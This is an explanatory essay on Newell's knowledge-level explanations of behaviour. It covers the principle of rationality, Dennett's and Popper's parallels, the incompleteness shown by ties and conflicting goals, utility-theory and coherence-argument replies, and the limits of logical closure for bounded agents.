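# The limits of explaining behaviour by knowledge and goals

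## What is a knowledge-level explanation?

A knowledge-level explanation accounts for what a person, animal or machine does by citing what it knows and what it wants, and assuming that it uses its knowledge to get what it wants. It leaves out nerves, memory and program code. The computer scientist Allen Newell named this kind of explanation in 1980, but the practice is far older. Most people explain most of what their neighbours do this way, and many also explain what their computers do this way.

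Suppose a woman has agreed to meet a friend at a restaurant. She knows where it is and wants to keep the appointment, so the friend expects her to turn up. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, gave this example along with a shorter one, in which we expect a man to fix something because he knows about cars. The friend's prediction requires only a goal, a piece of knowledge, an action within the woman's power, and the assumption that she will use her knowledge to choose an action that serves her goal. If her train breaks down, the friend was wrong about what she was able to do. The prediction also fails if she forgets, because the friend's reasoning didn't consider how her memory works.

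### Newell's proposal

Newell, of Carnegie Mellon University, set out the idea at Stanford in August 1980, in the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Researchers in the field then used "representation" fairly exactly, to mean the data structures in which a program holds a problem or some facts about the world, together with the operations that read and write them. They used "knowledge" loosely, for whatever it is that a representation has. A long questionnaire on the subject had just drawn about 80 replies from people working on it, and the respondents agreed on no question of substance. Newell proposed treating knowledge as distinct from the structures that hold it and giving it a level of its own.

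The word "level" comes from computer engineering. At the lowest level, that of devices, engineers work with electrons and magnetic domains. At the levels above, they work with currents and voltages, then bits, and then, at the program level, symbolic expressions. Newell also called the program level the symbol level. Each level has a medium, components that process the medium, laws for assembling components into systems, and laws that describe how those systems behave. People can work at one level while knowing almost nothing about the others. A programmer, for example, may never have looked at a logic circuit. But engineers can build everything at one level from what the level below provides. Newell hypothesised that one more level lies directly above the symbol level, with knowledge as its medium.

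A system at this level is an agent. It has a body with which it can act on its surroundings, a set of actions, a set of goals, and knowledge. These parts have no particular arrangement, so complex agents do not arise from combining simple ones. The agent's knowledge has no size limit. In a later restatement, *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) say that whatever an agent has learned remains available for all its future goals, and that nothing restricts its ability to use that knowledge. No physical system meets this description, but some come closer than others, and they proposed measuring intelligence by how close a system comes.

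A single law, which Newell called the principle of rationality, governs the agent's behaviour. If the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. "Selects" here means that the action joins a set of candidates. If several candidates remain, the principle implies only that the agent will take one of them. It contains no notion of the best action. Newell likened it to the global principles of physics, such as Fermat's principle that light takes the path of least time, but those usually pick out a minimum or a maximum and this one does not. If the woman knows that she can reach the restaurant by a slow bus or a fast train, both are candidates, unless saving time is also among her goals.

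Newell then defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. He conceded that this might seem perverse. One would expect to find out what a system knows by some independent test, and then predict what it will do. On Newell's definition there is no independent test, and to have knowledge is to behave as the ascription and the principle together predict.

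Newell took all knowledge to be liable to error, so a false belief that guides action counts as knowledge in his sense. Philosophers, by contrast, have often taken knowledge to be justified true belief and worried about when a person can be certain, but Newell set that worry aside. He also used a chess position to argue that knowledge is not an object anyone could find inside the agent. A player who wants to win may need to know whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it can do so next move, whether it can if the bishop moves, whether it can if the rook is ever captured, and so on with no obvious stopping point. Although the board and the player are finite, Newell held that an observer cannot say in advance where the player's list of answers will stop without a model of how the player thinks, and the knowledge level does not include such a model.

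The player has a finite structure and a set of processes that get answers out of it. The player's knowledge is everything those processes could in principle produce. Newell accepted that an agent holding a set of logical statements therefore knows their logical closure, which is everything that follows from them and more than any real agent works out.

### What the description leaves out

The finite structure and the processes belong to the symbol level. Newell summarized the relation between the two levels by saying that representation equals knowledge plus access. For example, a printed telephone directory contains the owner of every number in it, so at the knowledge level a person with the directory knows the owner of each number as surely as the number of each owner. At the symbol level, finding a number from a name takes seconds, but finding a name from a number can take days because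 the reader may have to go through the whole book.

The architecture is the fixed part of a system that stores, retrieves and applies what it knows. Newell's address used the word in the engineering sense, for the hardware organisation that runs a machine language, but his later work with Rosenbloom and Laird used it more broadly. Soar, the program they were developing as a candidate for general intelligence, has a long-term memory of rules, each with conditions and actions, a working memory for the current situation, and a fixed procedure that weighs the preferences the rules retrieve and chooses the next step. The content of the rules is knowledge, while the architecture determines how the system matches them against the situation and what it does when they give no clear preference.

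People leave all this out mostly because they cannot see it. The friend in the restaurant has no access to the woman's memory, but can see the town they both live in and ask her what she wants. Newell described the knowledge level as an attempt to build the best possible model of an agent from information available outside it. Goals are an exception because they are internal, but they change slowly, and an observer can infer them from behaviour or, with adult humans, ask about them.

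Designers have a different reason for describing a system by its knowledge, which is that its internal workings do not exist yet. Someone planning a speech recognition program can decide, before anyone has written the code, that a certain table will hold the knowledge of how neighbouring sounds affect one another. The designer may be wrong to believe that suitable code can be found, or the code may run too slowly to be useful, but the specification makes sense without the code.

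This omission limits what a knowledge-level explanation can predict, even in simple cases. *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level* (Young and West, 2018) gives the example of a person answering a question. She can answer because she knows the answer, but how long she takes depends on how her memory stores and retrieves it. An observer who cares only about the answer can ignore retrieval, but knowledge and goals are not enough to predict whether she will answer in time. Newell acknowledged this limit and called the level "radically incomplete", meaning that whole ranges of behaviour may be describable only at the symbol level.

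### From knowledge to action and back

Newell's scheme always involves an agent and an observer. The observer ascribes some knowledge, K, and some goals, G, to the agent and computes from these what the agent will do. The agent contains a symbol system that makes it act as if it had K and G. The observer does its computing with another symbol system, which is probably quite different. Neither contains a physical thing that *is* K. The observer can predict the agent's action without a theory of how the agent thinks, by taking on the agent's goals, looking at the surroundings they share, and working out what it would do itself. This may be why people find the method easy to use even if they have never heard of it.

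*A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, illustrates the scheme in both directions with an agent called Garfield, who likes lasagna. It begins with the forward direction, from knowledge and goals to behaviour. Garfield is hungry, and he knows that there is a pan of lasagna in the refrigerator and that he can open the refrigerator, take the lasagna out and eat it. An observer who knows all this and assumes that Garfield is rational predicts that he will do so.

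Usually, though, the observer doesn't know in advance what the agent knows, so Dietterich applies the principle in reverse, inferring goals and knowledge from behaviour. The observer watches Garfield walk to the refrigerator, open it, take out a plate of lasagna, a meat loaf and a carton of milk, and consume them all. This would be rational if Garfield wanted to eat large quantities of food, knew that everything in the refrigerator was food, and knew how to get at it. The observer ascribes this goal and knowledge to him and uses them to predict what he will do next. If a plate of lasagna now appears across the room, Garfield should walk over and eat it. This prediction also assumes that Garfield has seen the plate and taken it for lasagna. The observer assumes this because Garfield recognised lasagna before and the thing across the room looks like lasagna to the observer too.

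Dietterich points out that the knowledge and goals an observer infers backward from behaviour will always be consistent. Garfield may have wanted two incompatible things, or believed two contradictory ones, but he had resolved the conflict somehow by the time he moved, and the observer sees only the movement. Behaviour already observed can therefore always be made to look rational, so a good fit to the past is weak evidence that the ascription is right. The test is whether the ascription predicts what Garfield does when the plate is across the room.

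The observer's own limitations also affect the prediction. To predict behaviour from ascribed knowledge and goals, the observer has to compute, either mentally or with a program. Dietterich's example is STRIPS, an early planning program, which could stand in for Garfield in situations as simple as these. But STRIPS cannot construct some plans, and it can fall into endless loops. Garfield no doubt has failings too, but probably not the same ones.

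### Dennett's stance and Popper's principle

Newell was not the only one to arrive at this method, and comparing his version with others helps to show which parts are specific to him. The philosopher Daniel Dennett arrived at it by asking what beliefs are. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one considers what it is made of and applies the laws of physics, as a cook does in a simple way when predicting that a pot on the burner will boil. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance resembles Newell's level. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its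 purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett's best illustration is half of a telephone call. Mrs Gardner answers the phone in her kitchen and says, in effect, that the caller is coming home early, within the hour, with the boss for dinner, and should bring a bottle of wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and two people will get out, one with a bottle. Dennett imagines a Martian with a perfect knowledge of physics who reaches the same prediction by following every particle, including those involved when the car brakes to avoid a collision at a junction five miles away. The Martian would be right but would miss a pattern that holds across countless physically different ways of driving home with the wine.

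Dennett also saw that a correct prediction can be trivial. An observer can say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so predict correctly that it will not move. But the observer knew that already and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. This is a purer form of the problem with Dietterich's backward step. Dennett's remedy is to ask whether ascribing beliefs and desires lets the observer predict anything they could not predict before. It does in chess, where a player usually has a great many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. Treating the opponent as someone who wants to win therefore narrows the possibilities sharply, even when it does not single out one move.

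Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing exactly the same class of systems. He complained that Dennett's stance existed only in the observer's view, and Basden (2001), in *The Knowledge Level*, repeated the complaint twenty years later. The complaint does not fit Dennett's 1981 essay well. Dennett admits in the essay that his earlier writing had invited this reading, but he rejects it. He argues that an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether the stance then succeeds is an objective fact. One difference that remains is where the ascriptions start. Dennett begins from the agent's situation and asks what it ought to believe there, whereas Dietterich's reversal begins from what the agent did. Most observers presumably combine the two, as the observer of Garfield does on seeing the second plate.

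The philosopher Karl Popper also had a "rationality principle", for the social sciences. Miller (2012), in *The Rationality Principle Idealized*, recounts Popper's example of Richard, a man trying to cross a road. To explain Richard's path, we describe the cars, the traffic signs and the rules of the road, add his aim of getting across safely and what he knows of the situation, and then assume that he acts appropriately. Popper (1967), in *The Rationality Principle*, compares this last assumption to the laws of motion that make a model of the sun, earth and moon move. He calls it "almost empty", because all the information is in the model of the situation. He also calls it false, because a flustered driver who keeps trying to park where there is no space is not acting appropriately.

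Popper kept the principle anyway. He argued that it is a good approximation and that when an explanation fails, the researcher learns more by blaming the model of the situation than by blaming the principle. If Richard walks into the path of a car, for example, the researcher would ask what Richard had failed to see.

Young and West find Newell's principle apparently identical to Popper's, and suppose that Newell was referring to Popper's, although he did not cite it. That seems doubtful, because Newell credited his ideas to work on adaptive systems that his colleague Herbert Simon had begun in the 1940s, and by Miller's account an English extract of Popper's text came out only in 1985. The two men also use their principles differently. To explain the missing dinner guest, Popper would look again at what she wanted and what she had heard. Newell would allow that she wanted to come, knew where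 and when, and forgot. In that case the principle fails to describe her, and the explanation has to go down to the symbol level.

### A level of the system, or an observer's account of it

Newell insisted that levels are real. An engineer can describe any object by its mass, but only some electronic circuits have a logic level, because only some work with bits. Whether a system has a given level is therefore a matter of fact, and Newell treated the existence of the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that might be "dead wrong". He seems to have persuaded few people that the question mattered. Basden quotes him regretting, ten years later, that no one had taken this part of the proposal seriously.

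William Clancey, a researcher on expert systems, which were programs that reproduced the judgements of doctors and other specialists, argues in *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* (1989) that an observer produces a knowledge-level description, and that it describes the agent together with its surroundings over a stretch of time. He compares knowledge to tennis elbow. No process wholly inside or wholly outside the player explains the condition, which comes from a long history of a particular arm hitting balls. He also describes a computer at Stanford that crashed every autumn, when the first October rain got into the telephone lines and flooded the machine with spurious interrupt signals. Replacing its circuit boards would not have helped. On Clancey's view, an observer ascribes knowledge to describe recurring interactions between an agent and the world, and it is a mistake to look for that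 knowledge in the agent's head.

Clancey supports this by quoting sentences from Newell that are easy to read that way. Newell wrote that the observer and the agent both do without any physical structure that is the knowledge, and he defined knowledge entirely by reference to the agent's environment. But he also held that knowledge reduces to data structures inside the agent and the processes that work on them. Clancey denies this, and rejects the whole picture of stored representations that hidden processes match, retrieve and put back.

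Clancey's tennis elbow example does not fully support his conclusion. The history explains how the elbow was injured, but the damage is now in the tissue, and a doctor who examined the elbow without hearing the history could still say which movements will hurt tomorrow. Knowledge may be similar. Its content may make sense only in relation to the world, while whatever makes the agent act on it is inside the agent. Clancey's warning about observers is stronger. What Garfield "knows" depends partly on what the observer was able to notice, and a second observer with other interests may describe him differently. The dispute does not affect the prediction of Garfield's next meal, which is lasagna on both readings. It matters once a prediction fails, because someone who follows Newell will look for the cause in the agent's internal mechanisms, while someone who follows Clancey will also look at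 the surroundings, the past, and the person who made the prediction.

### Three ways to fall short

Sometimes a knowledge-level description yields no prediction, or only one too vague to use. If Garfield is in a kitchen with several refrigerators, the principle of rationality implies that he will open at least one, but not which. If he wants to eat but also to sleep as much as possible, an observer who knows both goals still cannot predict whether he will get up.

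At other times the description gives a definite prediction, but the agent does something else. Dietterich notes that no finite physical system can explore all the connections between its knowledge and its goals. Garfield might know where the lasagna is and how refrigerators open, but still go hungry because he has not put the two together. To correct the prediction, the observer would need to know something about how Garfield thinks or how long his thinking takes, rather than more about his goals.

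Sometimes the evidence does not determine which goals and beliefs to ascribe. Dietterich offers two other explanations of the raid on the refrigerator. Garfield may want to weigh as much as possible, and eat whether he is hungry or not. Or he may believe that the refrigerator is about to explode, and that the only way to prevent it is to open it and eat the contents. All three accounts make the raid rational. The plate across the room could help distinguish them, because a hungry Garfield would eat from it and one worried only about an explosion would not. Without such evidence, the observer can only choose the most plausible account, and Dietterich acknowledges that observers must judge plausibility from their own knowledge. This works well enough for cats and people, but observers have less knowledge to draw on when the system is of an unfamiliar kind. *grokking the intentional stance*,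 an essay on the web forum LessWrong that applies Dennett's idea to AI, argues that a model meant to hold in new situations needs further assumptions about the system's architecture and inductive biases. These biases are its built-in preferences among the generalisations that fit what it has learned from.

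## When do knowledge and goals fail to settle what an agent will do?

The principle of rationality gives an observer a set of candidate actions, which Newell called the selected set. The set often contains more than one action. Newell added principles that make it smaller, but he argued that no collection of such principles would always reduce it to a single action.

### Two auxiliary principles

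Suppose the woman with the restaurant appointment has two goals this evening, to arrive by eight and to spend less than £5 on the journey. She knows the following about four ways of getting there.

| | Arrives by eight | Costs less than £5 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | no | yes |
| Bus | yes | yes |
| Train | yes | yes |
| Taxi | yes | no |

An agent who wants to arrive by eight could take the bus, the train or the taxi. The main principle does not cover cases where several actions lead to one goal, but Newell's first auxiliary principle, the "equipotence of acceptable actions", does. If two actions both lead to a goal, the agent selects both, so here she selects all three. The taxi may be more comfortable, but comfort is not one of her goals, so it does not affect the selection.

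The selected set for spending less than £5 is walking, the bus and the train. Under Newell's second auxiliary principle, the "preference of joint goal satisfaction", an agent with two goals selects the actions that serve both, which leaves the bus and the train. Newell expected this principle to settle many otherwise ambiguous cases, because an agent may have general goals, such as saving effort or money, as well as the task in hand. If the woman also wants to avoid stairs, and the station has a long flight of them, only the bus remains.

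The selected set depends on what she knows, so it may not match what she can do. If the bus drivers are on strike and she hasn't heard, taking the bus stays in the set even though she can't.

The two principles do not break ties between equally acceptable actions. If she doesn't mind stairs, her knowledge and goals favour neither the bus nor the train. She will still take one of them, perhaps the bus because she happened to reach the bus stop first.

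They do not help with conflicting goals either. Suppose she knows that no buses or trains are running. Only the taxi will get her there on time, and only walking costs less than £5, so no action serves both goals. With three goals, there may be an action that serves each pair but none that serves all three, and the principle does not imply which pair she will satisfy.

Newell allowed that an observer could deal with some conflicts by ascribing preferences between goals. The woman may prefer to spend money and arrive on time rather than save it and arrive late. He meant a preference that doesn't rest on knowing how punctuality serves a higher goal. If she wanted to be punctual because her friend might offer her a job, the observer could treat getting the job as her goal and would need no extra preference.

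Uncertain outcomes are harder still, because the principle of rationality refers to an action that *leads to* a goal, and an action may do so only some of the time. Newell mentioned two standard ways of extending the principle, calculating expected values and minimising the maximum loss, which can favour different actions. Suppose the trains are running again but the buses are not, and that arriving on time by train is worth 10 to the woman, arriving on time by taxi is worth 7, and arriving late is worth 0. The train is on time nine times in ten and the taxi always is. The train's expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which beats the taxi's 7. But the worst result is 0 by train and 7 by taxi, so someone who guards against the worst case will take the taxi. To predict her choice, the observer must also know which rule she follows, because her goals and her knowledge of trains and taxis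 do not determine it.

### The princess and the two doors

One might hope that enough extensions of this kind would eventually determine every action. Newell denied it. His argument, set out in steps, is roughly this:

1. An agent in the real world may not know which of its actions will achieve which of its goals.
2. More knowledge will not always help, because there may be no state of knowledge that would determine the action.
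3. One reason is that an agent's goals may be incompatible, and nothing guarantees that some higher principle ranks them.
4. Agents in this position act anyway.
5. Some actions therefore do not follow from the agent's knowledge and goals, however far the principle of rationality is extended.

Newell illustrated this with Frank Stockton's short story "The Lady, or the Tiger?". A king discovers that his daughter has a lover and sends the man to the arena, where he must open one of two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger that will kill him, and behind the other is a beautiful lady whom he will marry. The princess finds out what is behind each door and that the lady is her chief rival. On the day of the trial she gives her lover a barely perceptible nod towards one of the doors, and he goes straight to it. Stockton ends the story by asking which door it was.

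The princess knows what is behind each door and that her lover will trust her. She wants him to live and doesn't want to lose him to her rival, but she cannot have both. Newell thought that a scientist could model everything she knew and still be unable to predict her choice. He saw the dilemma as hers, not as a flaw in the scientist's description.

A critic could answer that the princess must have preferred one outcome and that Stockton kept it from his readers. If she had a settled preference before the trial, an observer could add it to her goals and predict the nod. Newell's argument requires only that some agents, in some dilemmas, have no such preference until they have chosen. He did not prove that such agents exist, and an unfinished story cannot prove it. But the critic must make the much stronger claim that every agent already ranks every pair of outcomes it could face.

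The claim is easier to accept for groups. In *The Limits of Rationality*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1981) considered negotiations between industry and labour, or between a government and farmers. The parties reach a compromise, but he thought its details depended on the negotiators' quirks, "yesterday's weather, and other random happenings". He expected that no complete model of rationality would ever account for the results.

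### Why "radically" incomplete

Ties are enough to show that the knowledge level is incomplete. Newell called it *radically* incomplete because the gaps can cover whole ranges of behaviour, not just a few special situations or small departures.

He contrasted this with the levels below, which are also approximations, since a faulty transistor can make a program produce a result that nobody could explain from the program. But if the hardware works, a complete description of a system at the program, logic or circuit level, together with its starting state and inputs, is enough to predict everything the system will do. At the knowledge level, an observer who can list all of an agent's knowledge and goals may still be unable to predict its action, even if the agent is working perfectly.

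Newell acknowledged gaps at both ends of the older hierarchy. Engineers use the device level only to design components for circuits. The configuration level, which describes a computer as connected processors, memories and switches, has no full set of behavioural laws. He regarded it as closer to a pure abstraction than to a true level. He insisted, however, that the knowledge level was a true level with its own law of behaviour, even though he accepted that this law often fails to determine what an agent will do.

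Later in the address he also applied the term "radically incomplete" to people who fail to work out what follows from a new set of axioms. That is a different problem, because the description gives a wrong prediction about those people but no prediction at all in the princess's case.

### Would a full set of preferences close the gap?

The strongest reply to Newell comes from economics. It is that the problem may lie in describing agents by their goals, and might disappear if the observer used a full set of preferences. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992) points out that goals, as AI researchers typically use them, specify what an agent desires but not the relative merits of desirable alternatives, which is the difficulty with the taxi and the walk.

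Doyle set out the minimum requirements of the economic theory. Given any two alternatives, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Its preferences do not contradict each other, and if it likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. An observer can represent these preferences with a utility function, which assigns a higher number to whatever the agent likes better. Such an agent has at least one best choice from any finite set of alternatives, but several may tie for best. If the set is infinite, there may be no best choice. For example, someone who can name any sum of money and receive it has no best answer.

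When outcomes are uncertain, the observer needs to know how much the agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as how it ranks them. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in the 1940s. They defined a lottery as any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and imposed four conditions on preferences between lotteries.

The first is completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The second is transitivity, which rules out circular preferences. The third is continuity. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it finds some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. The fourth is independence. If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. The same holds for any other odds that leave some chance of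 A or B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meeting these conditions behaves as if it had assigned a number to each outcome and always preferred the lottery with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. In Doyle's example, a lottery with a 10% chance of an outcome worth 5 and a 90% chance of one worth 7 has an expected utility of 6.8. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

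This deals with many conflicts between goals, but it deals with the princess's only by assuming completeness, which requires that she either prefer one door or be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a small gift to one door should settle her choice, and it is hard to believe that it would. She may have no preference and still not be indifferent, in which case the theorem does not apply to her.

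One could try to defend completeness with what writers on AI safety call coherence arguments, which claim that an agent that does not behave as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a strategy that is worse than some alternative in a respect it cares about and better in none. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) denies that any theorem establishes this. In the discussion under *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024), Thornley explains that a theorem often cited for the claim applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley adds that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agrees about the theorem but considers it harmless to leave the condition unstated. In an answer to Newell, though, the omission matters, because whether agents have complete preferences is the point in dispute.

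### A utility function for any behaviour

Newell had anticipated the appeal to utility and answered it in a footnote. He granted that one can construct formal systems, or "utility fields", that seem to determine every action. But they do so by ascribing to the agent a complete set of preferences that directly specify its choice in every combination of circumstances. He wrote that this "actually abandons the enterprise", since knowledge of the surroundings no longer connects the agent's actions with its goals.

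The footnote is brief, but a construction in Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) makes the point exact. Take any agent and consider its policy, which is the rule that gives its next action for every possible history of the world up to that moment. Now define a utility function U(h, a), where h is a history and a is an action. Let U(h, a) equal 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then earns 1 at every step. Any agent that behaves differently earns less, so the first agent maximises U perfectly. (If some actions can bring the process to an early end, the definition needs a small change. After the first departure from the policy, every later step must also score 0, or an agent might gain by departing once in order to keep going.)

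The construction works whatever the agent does. Shah applies it to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table of randomly generated actions. Each of them perfectly maximises some utility function.

An observer of the princess in "The Lady, or the Tiger?" can write one utility function that gives 1 if she nods towards the lady's door and another that gives 1 if she nods towards the tiger's. Each fits one ending of the story, and the observer has no grounds for choosing between them before she nods. Afterwards, the right function only records what she did. Her knowledge also plays no part, because the function assigns value to the nod itself and not to anything the nod will bring about.

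Shah also imagines a twitching robot with a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on its movements, and would be willing to call this robot intelligent. By Newell's definition, however, the robot does not know what this part predicts, because an observer may ascribe to an agent only the knowledge that makes its behaviour follow from the principle of rationality.

Suppes had noticed the underlying problem decades earlier. He described a cancer patient deciding whether to have an operation that might give him many more years or kill him. Whichever the patient chooses, an analyst can find plausible assumptions under which the choice maximised expected utility. Suppes wrote that if the theory has to fit only one moment, it has enough adjustable quantities to fit any choice.

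### Restrictions that restore content

Suppes's remedy was to assume that people's beliefs and values stay fairly constant. An analyst who has fitted the theory to some of a person's choices must then use the same numbers to predict the rest, so the predictions can turn out wrong. In practice, analysts also need a theory of error, because nobody is perfectly consistent. Suppes regarded this as a separate limit on how far a purely rational account can explain what someone does.

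Another remedy is to restrict what the utility function can be about. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a world in which each action fully determines the next state and only the final state has value. Suppose an agent can get from any state to any other in one step, but always stays where it is. Staying in state A when it could move to B is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B. Staying in B is likewise optimal only if B is worth at least as much as A, so the two must be equally valuable. The same reasoning applies to every pair of states, so the agent's behaviour is optimal only if all final states are equally valuable, in which case any behaviour would be optimal. An observer would therefore be mistaken to think that this agent wants to end up in a particular state.

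This result holds only if the observer can assign rewards to final states alone. An observer who can also reward earlier steps can again make any policy optimal, by assigning large enough rewards to whatever the agent does. The proof also fails when the agent is unsure which state it is in, so it does not cover the uncertain outcomes that were a problem for Newell's principle.

Restricting preferences to final states makes the theory testable, but partly by excluding things that agents want, since people care about more than how things end up. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She wanted to spend some time in Paris, but judged by the final state alone, she wasted both fares. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) makes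 the same point about machines, whose utility functions may cover the states they pass through and the actions they take.

A looser restriction is that the observer must decide what counts as success before looking at the behaviour. One contributor to the 2024 discussion argues that most of the content of coherence theorems comes from this restriction, since any system does as well as possible by some measure invented for it, but not every system does well when measured by money or energy. Fernandez (2019) replies to Shah similarly in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepting that Shah's argument is technically sound but holding that a utility function is useful for prediction when it can be stated without referring to the behaviour it is supposed to explain. For example, "she wants to arrive by eight" meets this condition, but "she wants to do whatever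 she does" does not.

This seems the most useful of the restrictions, and it returns the observer to something close to Newell's original scheme. The observer has to name a goal that makes sense independently of the action, and use the agent's knowledge to connect that goal to the action. But goals of this kind may not cover every choice the agent faces, so the scheme's old gaps return.

### Preferences inside the agent

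Shah was arguing against the inference that a very intelligent AI must look like an expected utility maximiser and will therefore pursue goals dangerously. In an article defending coherence arguments, Grace makes two replies to him.

The first objection is that a theory can be informative without ruling anything out. Even if every behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, learning that an agent is becoming more coherent may still make some behaviours more likely than others. Grace thinks that an agent with muddled preferences about ordinary things such as money will probably end up with tidier preferences about the same things, and is unlikely to come to want one exact sequence of twitches. This is a fair objection to the claim that utility theory has no predictive value. But the prediction depends on an assumption about which preferences agents start with and how they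 revise them, and that assumption does not follow from the claim that they maximise utility.

Grace's second reply is that an agent can look coherent without being coherent. She imagines an automated assistant that signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades for $2 more to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and cannot go to the morning classes. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But suppose it actually acts on a liking for better memberships and a liking for saving money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change if it can detect the problem.

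To show that this inner difference is real, Grace describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agree.

Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that humans have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. The argument may not apply directly to a system that has nothing inside it resembling preferences.

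Her reply is persuasive about the cars, but it relies on more than an observer can ascribe from the behaviour so far. To predict which car will move, an observer has to find out what is going on inside each. Even if they learn that one person in the second car wants the mountain and the other wants the sea, they still can't predict where it will go, because that depends on how the two argue.

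## Why do agents not act on everything that follows from what they know?

Even when an agent's knowledge and goals point to a single action, the agent may not take it because it has not worked out that the action serves the goal. Suppose the woman with the dinner appointment knows that the restaurant closes on Mondays and that today is Monday. It follows that the restaurant is closed today, so at the knowledge level she knows this and will ring her friend to suggest somewhere else. Real people sometimes fail to connect two such facts and go to the restaurant anyway.

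### Why Newell kept logical closure

Newell adopted the idea that knowledge is the logical closure of a set of axioms, meaning the axioms and everything they imply, despite raising an objection to it himself. No human can know all the implications of an arbitrary set of axioms, so he asked how a theory that credits people with all of them could be correct, or even useful. He observed that philosophers had often considered the idea and that it had always failed on this question, because counterexamples are so easy to produce.

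His reason was that without a model of how an agent thinks, an observer cannot say where its inferences will stop, which is also why the chess player's list of answers was open-ended. Newell therefore assumed that the agent does whatever processing leads to the correct choice of action, except that this processing cannot go beyond the knowledge it starts from.

This makes closure a more reliable guide to what an agent will not do than to what it will do. Newell thought that when programmers say a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions, they mean that its existing processes could not produce the right move from its existing data, however much work they did. The program could make that move only by accident or if a programmer added something to it.

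Closure also has to start from what the agent knows, not from what is true. Newell discussed an example from John McCarthy in which Pat knows Mike's telephone number, and Mary has the same number. If Pat dials Mike's number, Pat also dials Mary's. But Pat may not know Mary's number, because Pat may not know that she shares it with Mike. If Pat doesn't know this, an observer who does must leave it out when working out what follows from Pat's knowledge.

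Newell wrote that the approximation is poor at predicting whether a person remembers a telephone number they just looked up, or what someone knows about a new set of mathematical axioms after a short time with them. He considered it good at predicting that people can find their way to the bedroom in their own house, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of numbers.

The telephone number is an odd counterexample to closure because recalling it requires no inference. The person knew the number and forgot it, whereas an agent at Newell's level keeps whatever it has once known. Cherniak (1983) found idealisations of memory almost universal in philosophy. These idealisations leave out limits on memory, some of which psychologists have measured. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, George Miller put the capacity of short-term memory at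 about seven items in 1956, and later work suggests that it may be as low as four. A ten-digit number is too long on either estimate, unless the person can group the digits into familiar chunks.

The same article describes an experiment that is even harder to fit to the knowledge level, because on Newell's account study can only add to what a student knows. Macrae and MacLeod (1999) gave people 20 facts about a fictional island, and half of the group then practised ten of them. Those who practised remembered these ten better than the rest of the group did, but remembered the other ten worse.

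A person given the new axioms may remember all of them and still not have drawn the conclusions. Adding a column of figures also takes inference, but the school method is a fixed routine, and a column twice as long takes about twice as much work. No such routine exists for deriving the theorems that follow from a set of axioms. The two cases seem to differ in how much work it takes to get from what the person knows to the answer, and closure ignores that work.

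Newell admitted that calling a theory an approximation is a dodge that can excuse anything. His defence was that AI researchers also had a second approximation, the symbol level, with models of how an agent searches for an action and retrieves what it needs. These models could explain where the first approximation fails. The defence is fair when somebody has such a model of the agent in question, but the friend waiting in the restaurant doesn't have one.

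### How fast the work grows

A simple calculation suggests that even a well-built machine would fall short of closure, and that people do so not only because they are slow and careless. A truth table lists every way in which a set of propositions could be true or false. One proposition needs two lines, two need four, and each further proposition doubles the number. Checking by this method that a set of beliefs is consistent means searching the table for a line on which all the beliefs are true.

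A truth table for 138 logically independent propositions, which is not many for a person to have views about, has 2^138 lines, or about 3.5 × 10^41. To finish in twenty billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe, a machine would have to check about 5.5 × 10^23 lines every second. No physical device could work that fast, since light would travel only about a third of the way across a proton in the time available for each line. Doubling the machine's speed would let it handle only one more proposition in the same time.

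Cherniak used a calculation of this kind in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 140 beliefs would give about 1.4 × 10^42 items to check, which would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years. It calls the items pairs of beliefs, which must be a slip, because 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The figure is 2^140, the number of lines in the truth table.

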